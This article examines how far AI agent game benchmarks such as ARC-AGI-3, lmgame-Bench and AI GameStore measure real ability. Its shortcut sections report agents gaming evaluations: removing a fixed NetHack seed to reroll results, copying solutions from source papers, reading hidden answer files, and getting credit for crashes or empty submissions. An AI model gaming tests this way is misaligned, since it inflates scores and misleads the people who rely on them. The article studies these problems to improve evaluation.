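A second Mario test is more convincing. Five models described the first two levels, and the researchers compared the descriptions with a fan wiki's text about the first level. Every model's description of the second level resembled that text more than its description of the first level did, so the models were evidently not reciting the wiki.

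The result was different for Ace Attorney, a courtroom game in which the player exposes lies by presenting evidence that contradicts the testimony. Fans have put full transcripts online. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases, and a program rated how similar each text was to the real script, with 1 as the maximum. As a baseline, the two real scripts have a similarity of 0.60 to each other.

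| Model (2024–25) | Similarity, first case | Similarity, second case | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 26 |
| o3 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.867 | 0.867 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.816 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.491 | 0.734 | 0 |

Across all 11 models, the correlation between similarity and game score was 0.77 (p = 0.005). Memory may have helped, but more capable models may also both remember more and reason better, which would produce the same correlation. Memory alone wasn't enough for a high score, since o1 scored 26 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6, even though they remembered the scripts about equally well.

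The researchers then tried to make the memories useless. They replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget the game, and required a reason for every action. Among six models, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer significant (p = 0.19). *lmgame-Bench* says the correlation disappeared, which is too strong. A correlation of 0.62 is still fairly high, and would have been significant with 11 models. A more informative test would measure how far each model's score fell when only the names and wording changed.

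The other four games in the suite, including Tetris and 2048, have so many possible positions that the exact ones a model faces are unlikely to have been in its training data. This protects against memorised solutions. A model could still have learned good strategy in training, but the 2048 prompt already supplies some, such as keeping the highest tile in a corner.

Evaluators can also ask a model about a game to check whether it has seen it before. *FlashAdventure* tested two models with ten questions about five of its games. GPT-4o gave partly correct answers to three, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to none. GPT-4o knew that a boy in the street had something to do with a newspaper, but suggested buying the paper in a shop. Some answers are easy to guess, such as whether the player can enter a tent at a campsite. The best question asks for a padlock's four-digit code, which a model is very unlikely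 to guess, and neither model knew it. Ten questions are too few to rule out that a model has seen any of the 34 games in the benchmark.

### Recognising a game from a picture

*OmniGameArena*, from June 2026, compares how recognisable whole benchmarks are. The researchers showed a model screenshots and asked it to name each game and describe how it works. They report results for only one model, which they name as Gemini.

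| Benchmark | Games | Named correctly | Mechanics described |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| lmgame-Bench | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

The researchers built the benchmark's 12 games themselves and searched the web to check whether the names, rules and task phrases already appeared there, so the zero is expected. The 50% is more interesting because the model can't have remembered the mechanics of six games that had never been published. It must have inferred them from the pictures, as anyone who has seen a few platform games would guess what to do with a figure, some ledges and a finish line.

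This complicates the researchers' interpretation of the other rows as evidence that the model retrieved the mechanics of older games from memory. The model described all six BALROG games correctly but could name only four. Some of the 100% must come from memory, but some probably comes from the same kind of inference that worked on the new games. A new game can still follow old conventions, so a test of discovery has to avoid those conventions too.

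### Why a hidden test set may not be enough

The standard protection against memorised answers is to keep the test secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, describes the fully private set of its fixed visual puzzles as "theoretically free from leakage", but the organisers had already found signs that secrecy was no longer enough.

The puzzles are grids of coloured squares, and models receive them as grids of digits. In its review of the 2025 results, ARC Prize (2025) quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one puzzle: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both pairings match ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. A model matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right once in 90 times.

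Knowing the colour code is not the same as knowing the answers, but it suggests that the model had met a lot of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how such exposure could defeat a private test:

1. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
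4. The improved model repeats the process, which can produce millions of puzzles.

If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, many of them will have a near-copy among those millions. The model then has less need to work out anything new, even though it has never seen the test. ARC Prize believes this has happened with both of its earlier puzzle sets. It can't tell whether companies did this deliberately, and it doesn't know how much their scores rose as a result.

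Practice on similar puzzles could also help explain why some models, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, did well on the second puzzle set but scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. The scores alone can't show how much of the gap comes from practice.

Practice of this kind produces real skill, though perhaps only at similar games. In a training experiment from *lmgame-Bench*, a small Qwen model practised a miniature version of Tetris. Its success rate on a variant with different blocks rose from 9.0% to 49.5%, but its success rate at Sokoban rose only from 11.3% to 13.3%. A score on the Tetris variant would accurately measure how well the model plays miniature Tetris, but it would be a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar games.

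Training on many games does not guarantee success in a new one. NitroGen, an agent trained on 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games, scored at most 12% in each of the seven single-player games in *OmniGameArena*. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored higher in all seven.

### How ARC-AGI-3 tries to stay new

ARC Prize set up a studio to make the games in ARC-AGI-3. Each game must differ from existing video games and from the studio's earlier ones. To compare two of the games, the developers ask whether a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solution programs combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

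Suppose two games each need a 300-line solution. The pair fails the check if a single program of 300 lines or fewer, half the two solutions' combined length, can solve both. It therefore fails only if solving the second game requires almost no new code. If the solutions share 200 lines and each has 100 of its own, a joint program needs 400 lines, so the pair passes even though two thirds of each solution is the same.

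The check also misses some closely related games. If one game needs 100 lines and another needs 500, the threshold is again 300. No joint program can be that short, because the longer game alone needs 500, so the pair passes even if the first game is an easy version of the second. The rule catches near-duplicates of similar size, and the studio has to judge the rest itself.

The second defence is to publish very little. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games come in two sets of 55:

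- The **semi-private set** is for testing commercial models. These run on their makers' computers, so every test sends the games to the company. ARC Prize considers the risk of a leak small, but it grows with use. In September, ARC Prize reported scores on this set for GPT-6 Astra alone under 12 combinations of harness and reasoning effort.
- The **fully private set** decides the competition, where agents run without internet access. Only a very limited number of partners receive it.

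The third defence counters mass-produced practice games. The developers made the private games differ in kind from the public ones, with a wider range of mechanics and little overlap. Training a model on a million variations of the public games would therefore mostly give it practice with mechanics that the private games don't use.

Faisal writes that the games "can't be memorized" because the set is hidden, which is probably true of the individual games. But all 135 share the same grid, 16 colours and few actions, and a company could have a model invent games in this format with every mechanic it can think of. Some would resemble the private games by chance. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to show systems that nobody has specially prepared, but it can only reach commercial models through their public interfaces and can't inspect their training data.

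François Chollet of ARC Prize expected companies to target the benchmark. In a February 2026 post, quoted in the replies to a comment by intenex on Hacker News, he wrote that scores would "go up fast" if big labs targeted it "like they did for ARC-2". Scores did go up fast, but general progress could also have caused this. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss whether the model had trained on similar games. Evaluators could look for signs of such training by changing the format, for instance by renumbering the colours or replacing the square grid with hexagons. Scores should fall more for a model that had learned the format than for one that relies on general skill.

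The winning approaches in the open competition are easier to examine. Frieder states that none of the agent's weights were trained on the test games, and that the agent learns about a game only through its context and its own files. The 75.56% result is therefore evidence that an agent can do well on games it hasn't practised. The agent may still have practised similar games, since one version also uses weights from reinforcement learning.

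### The program that scores 100%

ARC Prize's replay program, mentioned in the previous section, shows most clearly why a score on the public games proves little. The games contain no randomness, so the program can replay a person's recorded moves and always get the same result, without using the frames the games return.

If the starting position shifted by one square, a replay of recorded moves would probably fail within a few moves, but a player who understood the game would hardly be affected. The public games never change, so their scores can't distinguish the two.

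No serious entrant would submit a recording, but an agent's prior exposure to the games can take many forms short of that. A developer may test a harness on the public games, see where it fails, and add an instruction that fixes the problem. The instruction may be good general advice or a disguised solution to one level, and even the developer may not know which. The material also keeps growing, and in the spring ARC Prize counted more than a million plays of its games.

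The public games are still useful for finding out why an agent fails, because anyone can look at the game and the log together. ARC Prize went through the logs of every public run for its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The public games also allow rough comparisons between two versions of the same agent, provided nobody tuned either version to these games.

### Replacing the games

Any fixed set of games becomes outdated, so another approach is to keep making new ones. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that turns popular games into short, standardised copies. They started with about 8,000 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and from the games shop Steam, and kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess which of these would work as a test. A suitable game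 takes only a few minutes, has a measurable score, and doesn't require special knowledge the way poker does.

For each of the 100 games that remained, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version from a description. A language model tested the program and fixed errors, and then a person played it and asked for changes, such as a slower enemy or a clearer goal. This took about five rounds of two minutes each. Each game took about half an hour in total. People can use the same tools to create variants with new rules. The researchers publish 10% of the games and keep the rest private.

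They recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes, and tested seven models. The game paused every second so the model could choose its next actions. On a scale where the median person scores 100 in every game, the best model averaged 8.5. Models scored below 1 on 30% to 40% of the games, and typically scored 10 to 30 on most of the others.

The 8.5 is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so very low scores pull it down sharply. Ying and colleagues count any score below 1 as 1. If a model scored 1 on 35 games and 20 on the other 65, its ordinary average would be 13.4 and its geometric mean 7.0. If the minimum were 0.1 and the model scored 0.1 on those 35 games, its geometric mean would be 3.1. The choice of minimum therefore affects the 8.5, but not the conclusion that these models were far behind people. The tested models, which include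 GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old.

The copies are new programs, so a model can't have memorised their levels, but their rules are close to those of the originals. In a study by Ying and colleagues, people who watched clips of a copy and its original rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games. This similarity was intended, but it means that a model that has read about the original will know how to play the copy. Such knowledge matters less here than it would in ARC-AGI-3, because every prompt includes a description of the game. It also helps less with the variants that have new rules, so the difference between an agent's scores on a copy and on its variant would give some idea of how much familiarity helped.

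Ying and colleagues also report that their public games resemble the private ones in difficulty and model performance. This makes the public games a good practice test for an honest developer. By ARC Prize's argument, it also makes the private set easier to prepare for. The method that produces a test game in half an hour can produce training games just as quickly. An evaluator therefore has to choose between public games that predict the private score and public games that reveal little about the private set.

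Contamination is a smaller worry when scores are this low, because exposure to a game usually raises a score and so explains a high score more easily than a low one. The models had surely been trained on many of these popular games in some form, but they still did badly.

### What familiar games can still test

*lmgame-Bench* uses famous games because their designers had already tuned them to challenge people's perception, memory and planning. A more basic reason to keep famous games is that many tests measure whether an agent can act on what it knows, so prior knowledge is a legitimate part of the set-up.

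Familiar games show the gap between what an agent knows and what it can do more clearly than unfamiliar ones, where the agent might fail simply because it hasn't worked out the rules. In *FlashAdventure*, GPT-4o knew more about the games than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it completed 4.6% of the milestones in the same harness, while Claude completed 6.6%. Guides to Pokémon's caves have been online for decades, but Claude Opus 4.6 still spent months in one cave.

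Models differ in what they remember, so if one finishes a familiar game and another doesn't, the first may be better at acting or may just have read more about the game. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving every model the same guide, as Phan and colleagues did with the official hint booklets for the Infocom adventures. GPT-5 still didn't finish every game, and missing information is an unlikely explanation because the hints were in its input throughout.

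## Can an agent score well without the ability being tested?

An agent that has never seen a game can't recall the solution, but it may still win without working out how the game works. It can search blindly, trying so many actions that some combination succeeds, or it can exploit a weakness in the software that runs and scores the test. Blind search stays within the rules of the game, so evaluators have to guard against it through the design of the levels and the scoring. Good level design doesn't protect against weaknesses in the software.

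### Winning by trying everything

From 18 July to 19 August 2025, before ARC-AGI-3 was finished, ARC Prize ran a preview competition that showed how far blind search could get. Developers practised on three public games, and their agents then played three private ones. The aim was to complete the most levels (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports the top entries' results.

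| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search with a small neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search with a map of states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search with a map of states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with some rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
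| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, often crashed | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

StochasticGoose, the Tufa Labs program mentioned earlier, learned which actions change the screen, but nothing in its method represents the goal of a game. In one public game, it made almost 350 clicks that did nothing before it had learned which objects respond and concentrated on those. It then kept causing changes until one happened to complete the level. It used about 14,000 actions for every level it completed.

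*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the third-placed entry, which doesn't learn at all. The agent divides the picture into single-coloured pieces, which reduces the 4,096 possible clicks to a short list, and clicks first on those that look most like buttons. It also keeps a map of every screen it has seen and the actions it has tried on each. When it has nothing new to try on the current screen, it takes the shortest route to a screen with an untested action. In eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. It got stuck on levels with too many possible states to visit.

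Rudakov and colleagues also compared methods with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. Purely random play completed six private levels, while Fluxonian, the best language-model entry, which used GPT-4.1, had completed five in the official evaluation. Fluxonian had only one run, so a difference of one level means little. But completing five levels is little evidence of understanding if random play can complete six. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search".

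The scores in the last column also reflect efficiency, which changes the ranking. Tomas Engine completed one level in 79 actions and scored slightly higher than the graph-based program, which completed 12. In the full benchmark, where efficiency decides the result, StochasticGoose's 350 idle clicks alone would exceed the action limit on most levels. The Tufa Labs team looks back at the method and its collapse under efficiency scoring in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026).

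By June 2026, language models had largely replaced search. ARC Prize reports that all three winners of that month's milestone prize were language-model agents, including The Duck from Tufa Labs. These agents still used some search. For example, when the second-placed agent needs a fallback or an exploratory click, fixed rules direct it to small, unusually coloured shapes, and it stops clicking on kinds of object that never respond.

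### Checks against lucky wins

*ARC-AGI-3* describes automatic checks that ARC Prize added for the full benchmark. A program plays each game at random for up to 50,000 steps and should not complete any level. It then plays for a million steps and must not complete any level after the first. Another million random steps are mainly for finding crashes and faulty frames.

The developers also estimate the odds of a random win directly. Starting from the opening position of a level, a program tries the available actions and builds a graph in which each distinct state is a point and each action is an arrow to the state it leads to. Different routes to the same state end at the same point, which keeps the graph much smaller than a list of all possible games. If the graph is complete, the winning chance v(s) of random play from a state s with m actions is the average over the states those actions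 lead to:

v(s) = (1/m) Σ v(s′),

where v is 1 for a completed level and 0 for a failed attempt. If the graph is too large to complete, counting every unexplored state as a failure gives a lower bound on the odds, and counting every one as a win gives an upper bound. ARC Prize's limit is one random win in 10,000 attempts.

Suppose a level has four keys and requires an exact sequence of presses, and any wrong press ends the attempt. If the sequence is six presses long, random play wins once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, which is too often. A seventh press reduces this to once in 16,384, which is rare enough for the level to pass.

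But a level that is hard to win by random play may still be easy to search. Suppose the sequence has 12 presses and a wrong press sends the player back to the start. Random play wins about once in 17 million attempts, so the level passes the limit easily. An agent that remembers what it has tried needs at most 246 presses, because it makes at most three wrong presses at each position and, after each one, repeats the correct presses it already knows. The random-play checks would therefore not have stopped the graph-based program. ARC-AGI-3 relies on its efficiency score to counter such programs, which works only if people find a quicker way than trying every key.

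The first level of a game is allowed to exceed the limit. In ls20, a game in which the player moves around a map, random play completes the first level once in 355 attempts. The 50,000-step check, if applied literally, would probably reject this level, since 50,000 steps allow more than 355 attempts if each lasts under 140 steps. ARC Prize accepts such levels because the first level is a tutorial. It needs a short solution that a player can find by experimenting, and random play can sometimes find it too. A lucky win there adds little to the game's score because the first level has the smallest weight.

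An agent with a wrong theory of the game can also pass a level by luck. ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of the game ka59 even though it had misread a basic rule. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but the model kept trying to fill each target by clicking it and never recovered. Failing the first level might have led it to reconsider its theory sooner.

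*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) claims that trivial strategies win all 25 public games, but the evidence is weak. In Liew's test, random play won none of them within 200 actions. In 18 games, a click without coordinates crashed the game, and the software on Liew's computer recorded the crash as a win. Other wins came from repeating one action 50 to 200 times, which is unlikely to complete six or more different levels. The crashes show how a software error can make a failure count as a success.

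### When the ability is no longer necessary

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a general condition called *protocol validity*. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the test's protocol keeps that ability necessary for success. The *protocol* is everything that governs a test run, including what the agent can see and do, what feedback it receives and how the evaluator scores the result. Recording a crash as a win would violate this condition.

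One of the tasks they examined asks for the smallest possible neural network that can judge positions in Connect-3, a simple board game. The answers for the hidden test positions were in a file that the agent could read. Shao and colleagues separate what can go wrong here into three steps:

1. **Exposure:** the protocol makes a shortcut available, in this case the file of answers.
2. **Use:** the agent takes the shortcut, for example by submitting a program that looks up the answers and a network with no parameters at all.
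3. **Misleading score:** the evaluator gives full marks and reports them as skill at building small networks.

The records of the Connect-3 task show only exposure, not use, so the researchers don't accuse the agent of anything. Opening a forbidden file isn't enough for an accusation either if nothing from the file reaches the submission. A score can also be misleading without any such use. In one run, an agent was supposed to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading it, and the evaluation software gave the empty submission a perfect score.

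The researchers measure the damage as a gap,

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. One task provides data on several variables and asks which of them cause which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that simply relied on this order scored 0.639, up from 0.018 without it, so G = 0.621. In the five cases for which the researchers had both scores, the gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. These are individual cases and don't show how much shortcuts inflate an average score.

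### How common are shortcuts?

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks and reported a problem in 431 of them (18%). The table shows some of the results. An asterisk marks benchmarks for which the researchers had already picked out suspicious runs.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
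| SWE-bench Verified* | 106 | 21.7% |
| Terminal-Bench* | 52 | 7.7% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 1.0% |
| Five other sets combined | 820 | 0% |

Most of these benchmarks are coding or research tasks, and none is a suite of games, so the rates can't be applied to games. The rates also vary so much between benchmarks that the 18% is not very informative. It falls to about 5% without Frontier Science, a set of scientific research questions.

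The two highest rates measure different things. The Frontier Science rate covers only successful runs. Of all 960 attempts, 34% both succeeded and showed a problem. In most of these, the agent found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The AutoLab rate counts tasks in which a shortcut existed, whether or not the agent took it. In one of these tasks, the agent could have read the expected results from a file but wrote a genuine program instead.

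Four of the five sets with no problems are internal tests that Tencent's Hunyuan team appears to have built, and several of the researchers work at Tencent. Private tests may be safer, since agents can't find the answers online, but an audit by someone outside the company would be more convincing.

The audit, called HackDetect, uses GPT-5.5 to judge the evidence. The model has to cite specific events and files, and its findings must match the original records. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, HackDetect flagged 31, and 29 of those were correct. It missed 9 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied. If it made errors at the same rate on all 494 runs, the true share of runs with copying would be about 80% instead of 67%.

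These labels mostly test whether the judge recognises copying from a paper. The judge also matched all 21 human labels on a set of machine-learning tasks, but that is a small sample. The researchers consider predictable random numbers and timing tricks the hardest shortcuts to detect, because the submitted code looks normal. A rate of flagged runs near zero may therefore mean that a benchmark has few shortcuts or that the judge missed them. On Frontier Science, GPT-5.5 flagged 65.0% of its own runs and 69.7% of Kimi K2.6's. The difference could be due to chance, but some leniency towards its own work is still possible.

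In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with a tool called BenchJack. They obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, and found 219 flaws in total. Their audit shows which exploits are possible, while HackDetect looks for exploits that agents actually used.

### Rerolling the dungeon

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how an agent can get a high game score in an unintended way. The benchmark gives agents many hours to improve a solution and lets them submit it repeatedly for scoring. One task uses NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon from a starting number called a *seed*. The test used a fixed seed, which would have made results repeatable.

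The agent removed the fixed seed, so luck could make one submission score far higher than another. Over 311 submissions, the best score was 1,501 and the average was 484. A result with a 1% chance per game has about a 96% chance of occurring at least once in 311 games (1 − 0.99³¹¹). If we take the average as the intended score, the gap is about 1,000 points, or two thirds of the best score. This may overstate the effect of luck somewhat, since the average may include early, weaker versions of the solution.

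Fixing the seed can also inflate scores. In another EdgeBench task, controlling a simulated two-legged walker, the judge reused one seed. The agent's solution scored 301.5 on that seed but only about 12 on average. An agent can tune its solution to a single fixed seed or, if it can choose the seed, keep trying until it gets lucky. Averaging over many seeds that the agent can't see or change would prevent both. Zhu and colleagues revised or excluded the tasks in which they found such problems.

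### A flaw in the test or a finding about the agent?

A test is flawed if an agent can succeed without the ability being tested, even if no agent has done so yet. To judge the agent, we need to know more, above all whether it took the shortcut deliberately and had reason to think the evaluator didn't want it to. The empty summary that got full marks shows that the test is flawed, but not whether the agent was dishonest. StochasticGoose didn't break any rules, so its win mainly shows that the preview games needed better levels.

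The NetHack case is less clear. The score was invalid whatever the agent intended, but removing the seed also changed how the test worked. The agent broke a rule if its instructions told it to leave the seed alone. Otherwise, it may have treated the seed as another setting it was free to improve.

Descriptions of such cases can suggest intent without evidence. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes a NetHack agent from 2024 whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle. Hallucination in NetHack makes creatures look like other creatures, and the agent got credit by hallucinating the Oracle. The researchers describe this as an attempt to "feign success". But if the reward depends on what appears on the screen, learning from it would not teach a program to distinguish a real Oracle from an imaginary one.

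Hidden-rule games make intent even harder to judge, because the agent is told only to win. *ARC-AGI-3* considers a level that takes people 20 actions but takes an AI only two because it finds an exploit. The cap on level scores stops this from distorting the average, but the agent still gets the maximum score for the level. It would be unfair to call this cheating, since nobody told the agent which solution the designers intended.

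Evaluators can also disagree about which ability a task is meant to test. In one Terminal-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a strong fighter for Core War, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer's memory. The test ran 100 rounds against the same opponent and let the fighter store information between rounds. The model's fighter tried two ready-made strategies, counted which one won more often, and used that one for the remaining rounds. Shao and colleagues consider the score misleading because the fighter depends on meeting the same opponent repeatedly. But adapting to an opponent is also a skill, and the test allowed it. Evaluators who want a fighter that is good from the first round should clear its stored information after each round.

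Researchers can plant shortcuts on purpose to see whether agents take them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this in 21 text games. In its version of Wordle, the agent can also browse some files, one of which contains the secret word. Ordinary software records whether the agent opens that file, so the result doesn't depend on a model as judge. Each run consists of three games in a row. Averaged over four kinds of shortcut, GPT-5.4 took a shortcut in 8.5% of its runs and Grok 4.1 Fast in 28.5%, with ten other models in between.

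All the models had the same opportunities, so large differences between them are evidence about the models. But the software counts the file as soon as the agent opens it, even if the agent never uses the word. It would therefore treat an agent that looks through every file before playing the same as one that went looking for the answer. Shao and colleagues would classify the first agent's run as exposure without use.

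When researchers explicitly forbade shortcuts, the five models they tested took fewer of them, but the rate didn't fall to zero. In a separate experiment, most models took more shortcuts as the games got harder. The few successes on a test that is too hard for current agents may therefore be the ones that most need checking.

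## How repeatable are the scores, and how sound is the human baseline?

An agent that plays the same game twice rarely makes the same moves both times. To measure how much this affects scores, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) ran one agent ten times on the same 20 games from ARC-AGI-3, with the same model settings and harness. The agent averaged 48.5%, but single runs ranged from 43.4% to 55.4%, a gap wide enough to be mistaken for a difference between two agents.

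Scores for individual games varied far more. In a typical game, the standard deviation across the ten runs was 18.8 points, and in the least stable game it was 30.8. Averaging over many games cancels much of this variation. If the games vary independently, the standard deviation of a 20-game average should be about 18.8/√20 = 4.2 points, and the measured value was 4.0.

### Chance in the model and in the game

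Part of the variation comes from the model, which usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether temperature 0 makes results repeatable. The study ran three models in two harnesses on 500 programming tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation. Even at that setting, rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change which token the model picks.

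Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then led to different solutions. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that an improvement of two or three points between single runs may be due entirely to chance.

The game can also add randomness. When Karten and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the opening of Pokémon Emerald several times in the same harness, the runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Movement in the game is mostly predictable, but battles involve chance. The variation in times therefore reflects both the model's randomness and the game's, and separating them would require replaying the game with its random events fixed.

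Super Mario Bros. scores were even less stable in *lmgame-Bench*, which measures the distance Mario covers. GPT-4.1 with the harness averaged 2,126 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1,778. An agent that pressed buttons at random averaged 987. With only three runs, this gap could be chance. The results list o1 and o3 at "±0.0" in Mario because the researchers ran these expensive models only once, and one run has no measurable spread.

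The effect of chance on scores depends on the agent and the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 conditions five times each and attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between runs of the same condition. Conditions with higher scores varied less between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

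GPT-6 Astra was much steadier in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which ran it five times on 50 computer tasks at low reasoning effort. It averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and 48 of the 50 tasks got the same score every time. Astra failed each of the other two tasks once, and the reported figures fit only if both failures happened in the same run. Four runs therefore scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%. An evaluator who had only the lowest-scoring run would have underestimated Astra by about three points.

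### Prompts and languages

Repeating a run doesn't show how much the score depends on choices that stay the same in every run, such as the wording of the prompt. *lmgame-Bench* found that even carefully written prompts could produce scores more than a standard deviation apart. It then used a program that rewrites a prompt, tests it in the game and keeps the changes that raise the average score across several models. In 2048, this reduced the variation between different starting prompts by 33.8% to 63.5%, depending on the model. The remaining variation is part of the uncertainty in any score from a single prompt.

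Prompt language is another such choice. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) pits a model against a copy of itself in six TextArena games, with each copy reading the game in a different language. The rules, board and legal moves stay the same, and native speakers checked the translations. If language made no difference, the two copies would win about equally often.

Three small open models played in eight languages, with 800 matches for each pair of languages in each game. A language's margin against another is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of matches, so +1 means it won every match and −1 means it lost every match. The researchers then averaged each language's margins against the other seven. The gap between a model's best and worst languages varied widely.

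| Model | Colonel Blotto | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn Poker | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 1.48 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 (3B) | 1.28 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

With 800 games per pair, gaps of 0.3 or more are too large to be due to chance. English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest. Some of the difference comes from illegal moves, since a player who makes one and doesn't correct it loses the game.

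In tic-tac-toe, Gemma did worst when it both read the game and reasoned in German, with a margin of −0.22. When it read in German but reasoned in English, its margin rose to +0.20, close to the +0.25 it got entirely in English, so its difficulty was mostly with reasoning in German rather than reading the board. The switch helped less in SimpleTak, a game in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board, and hardly changed the margins in Kuhn Poker. These models are tiny, so the gaps may be smaller in leading models, but a score from an English test is evidence only about play in English.

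### How much can 55 games tell us?

The choice of games also affects a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, and it would have scored somewhat differently on 55 other games from the same studio. We can work out how large this *sampling error* could be. For an average of 63%, scores vary most if the agent gets 100% in some games and 0% in all the others. The standard error of the average is then

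√(0.63 × 0.37 / 55) = 0.065,

or 6.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 13 points, so it runs from 50% to 76%. If the scores for individual games have a standard deviation of 30 points instead of the maximum of 48, the margin is 8 points.

This margin applies to estimates of how well Astra plays games of this kind. The claim that it scored 62.7% on these 55 games has no sampling error. Running Astra on the same games again would reduce the part of the error that comes from variation between its runs, but only adding more games can reduce the rest.

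Comparing two models is easier, because both play the same games. Subtracting their scores game by game removes the variation that comes from some games being harder than others. Suppose model A scores 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 in five games, and model B scores 85, 65, 44, 26 and 5. Each model's scores span 80 points, but A leads by 4 to 6 points in every game, with an average lead of 5.

In general, if two models' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across games and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the differences is

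√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With 55 games, σ₁ = σ₂ = 40 and ρ = 0.8, the margin of error for the gap between the models is about 7 points, or about 15 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points on the Standard harness, so under these assumptions the lead is convincing only if the analysis uses the pairing. Readers can't make this calculation unless the evaluator publishes the score for each game.

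Comparing scores game by game can also show that a lead comes from a single task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set-up that led another by an average of 0.054 over five tasks, or 0.27 in total. Its lead on one task was 0.300, so the other set-up was slightly ahead on the remaining four combined. The author then repeated every task three times, averaged the repeats and compared the five pairs of averages. This still gives only five observations, because repeating a task doesn't show how the agent would do on a different one.

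### What can a single run show?

ARC Prize runs each setting only once. Cost is an obvious obstacle to repeating runs. ARC Prize reports that the 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, or almost $360,000 in total. Five runs of each setting would cost about $1.8 million.

Each setting was run only once, so we have to estimate the noise from other data. The agent that played 20 games ten times had a standard deviation of 4.0 points across runs, which would be about 2.4 points over 55 games (4.0 × √(20/55)). The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

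Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning on the Standard harness. The 17.7-point gap is about five times the expected noise, so it is unlikely to be chance if Astra is about as consistent as the other agent. But a single run can't rule out a fault that affected many games at once, such as a server problem, and it doesn't show why less reasoning would help.

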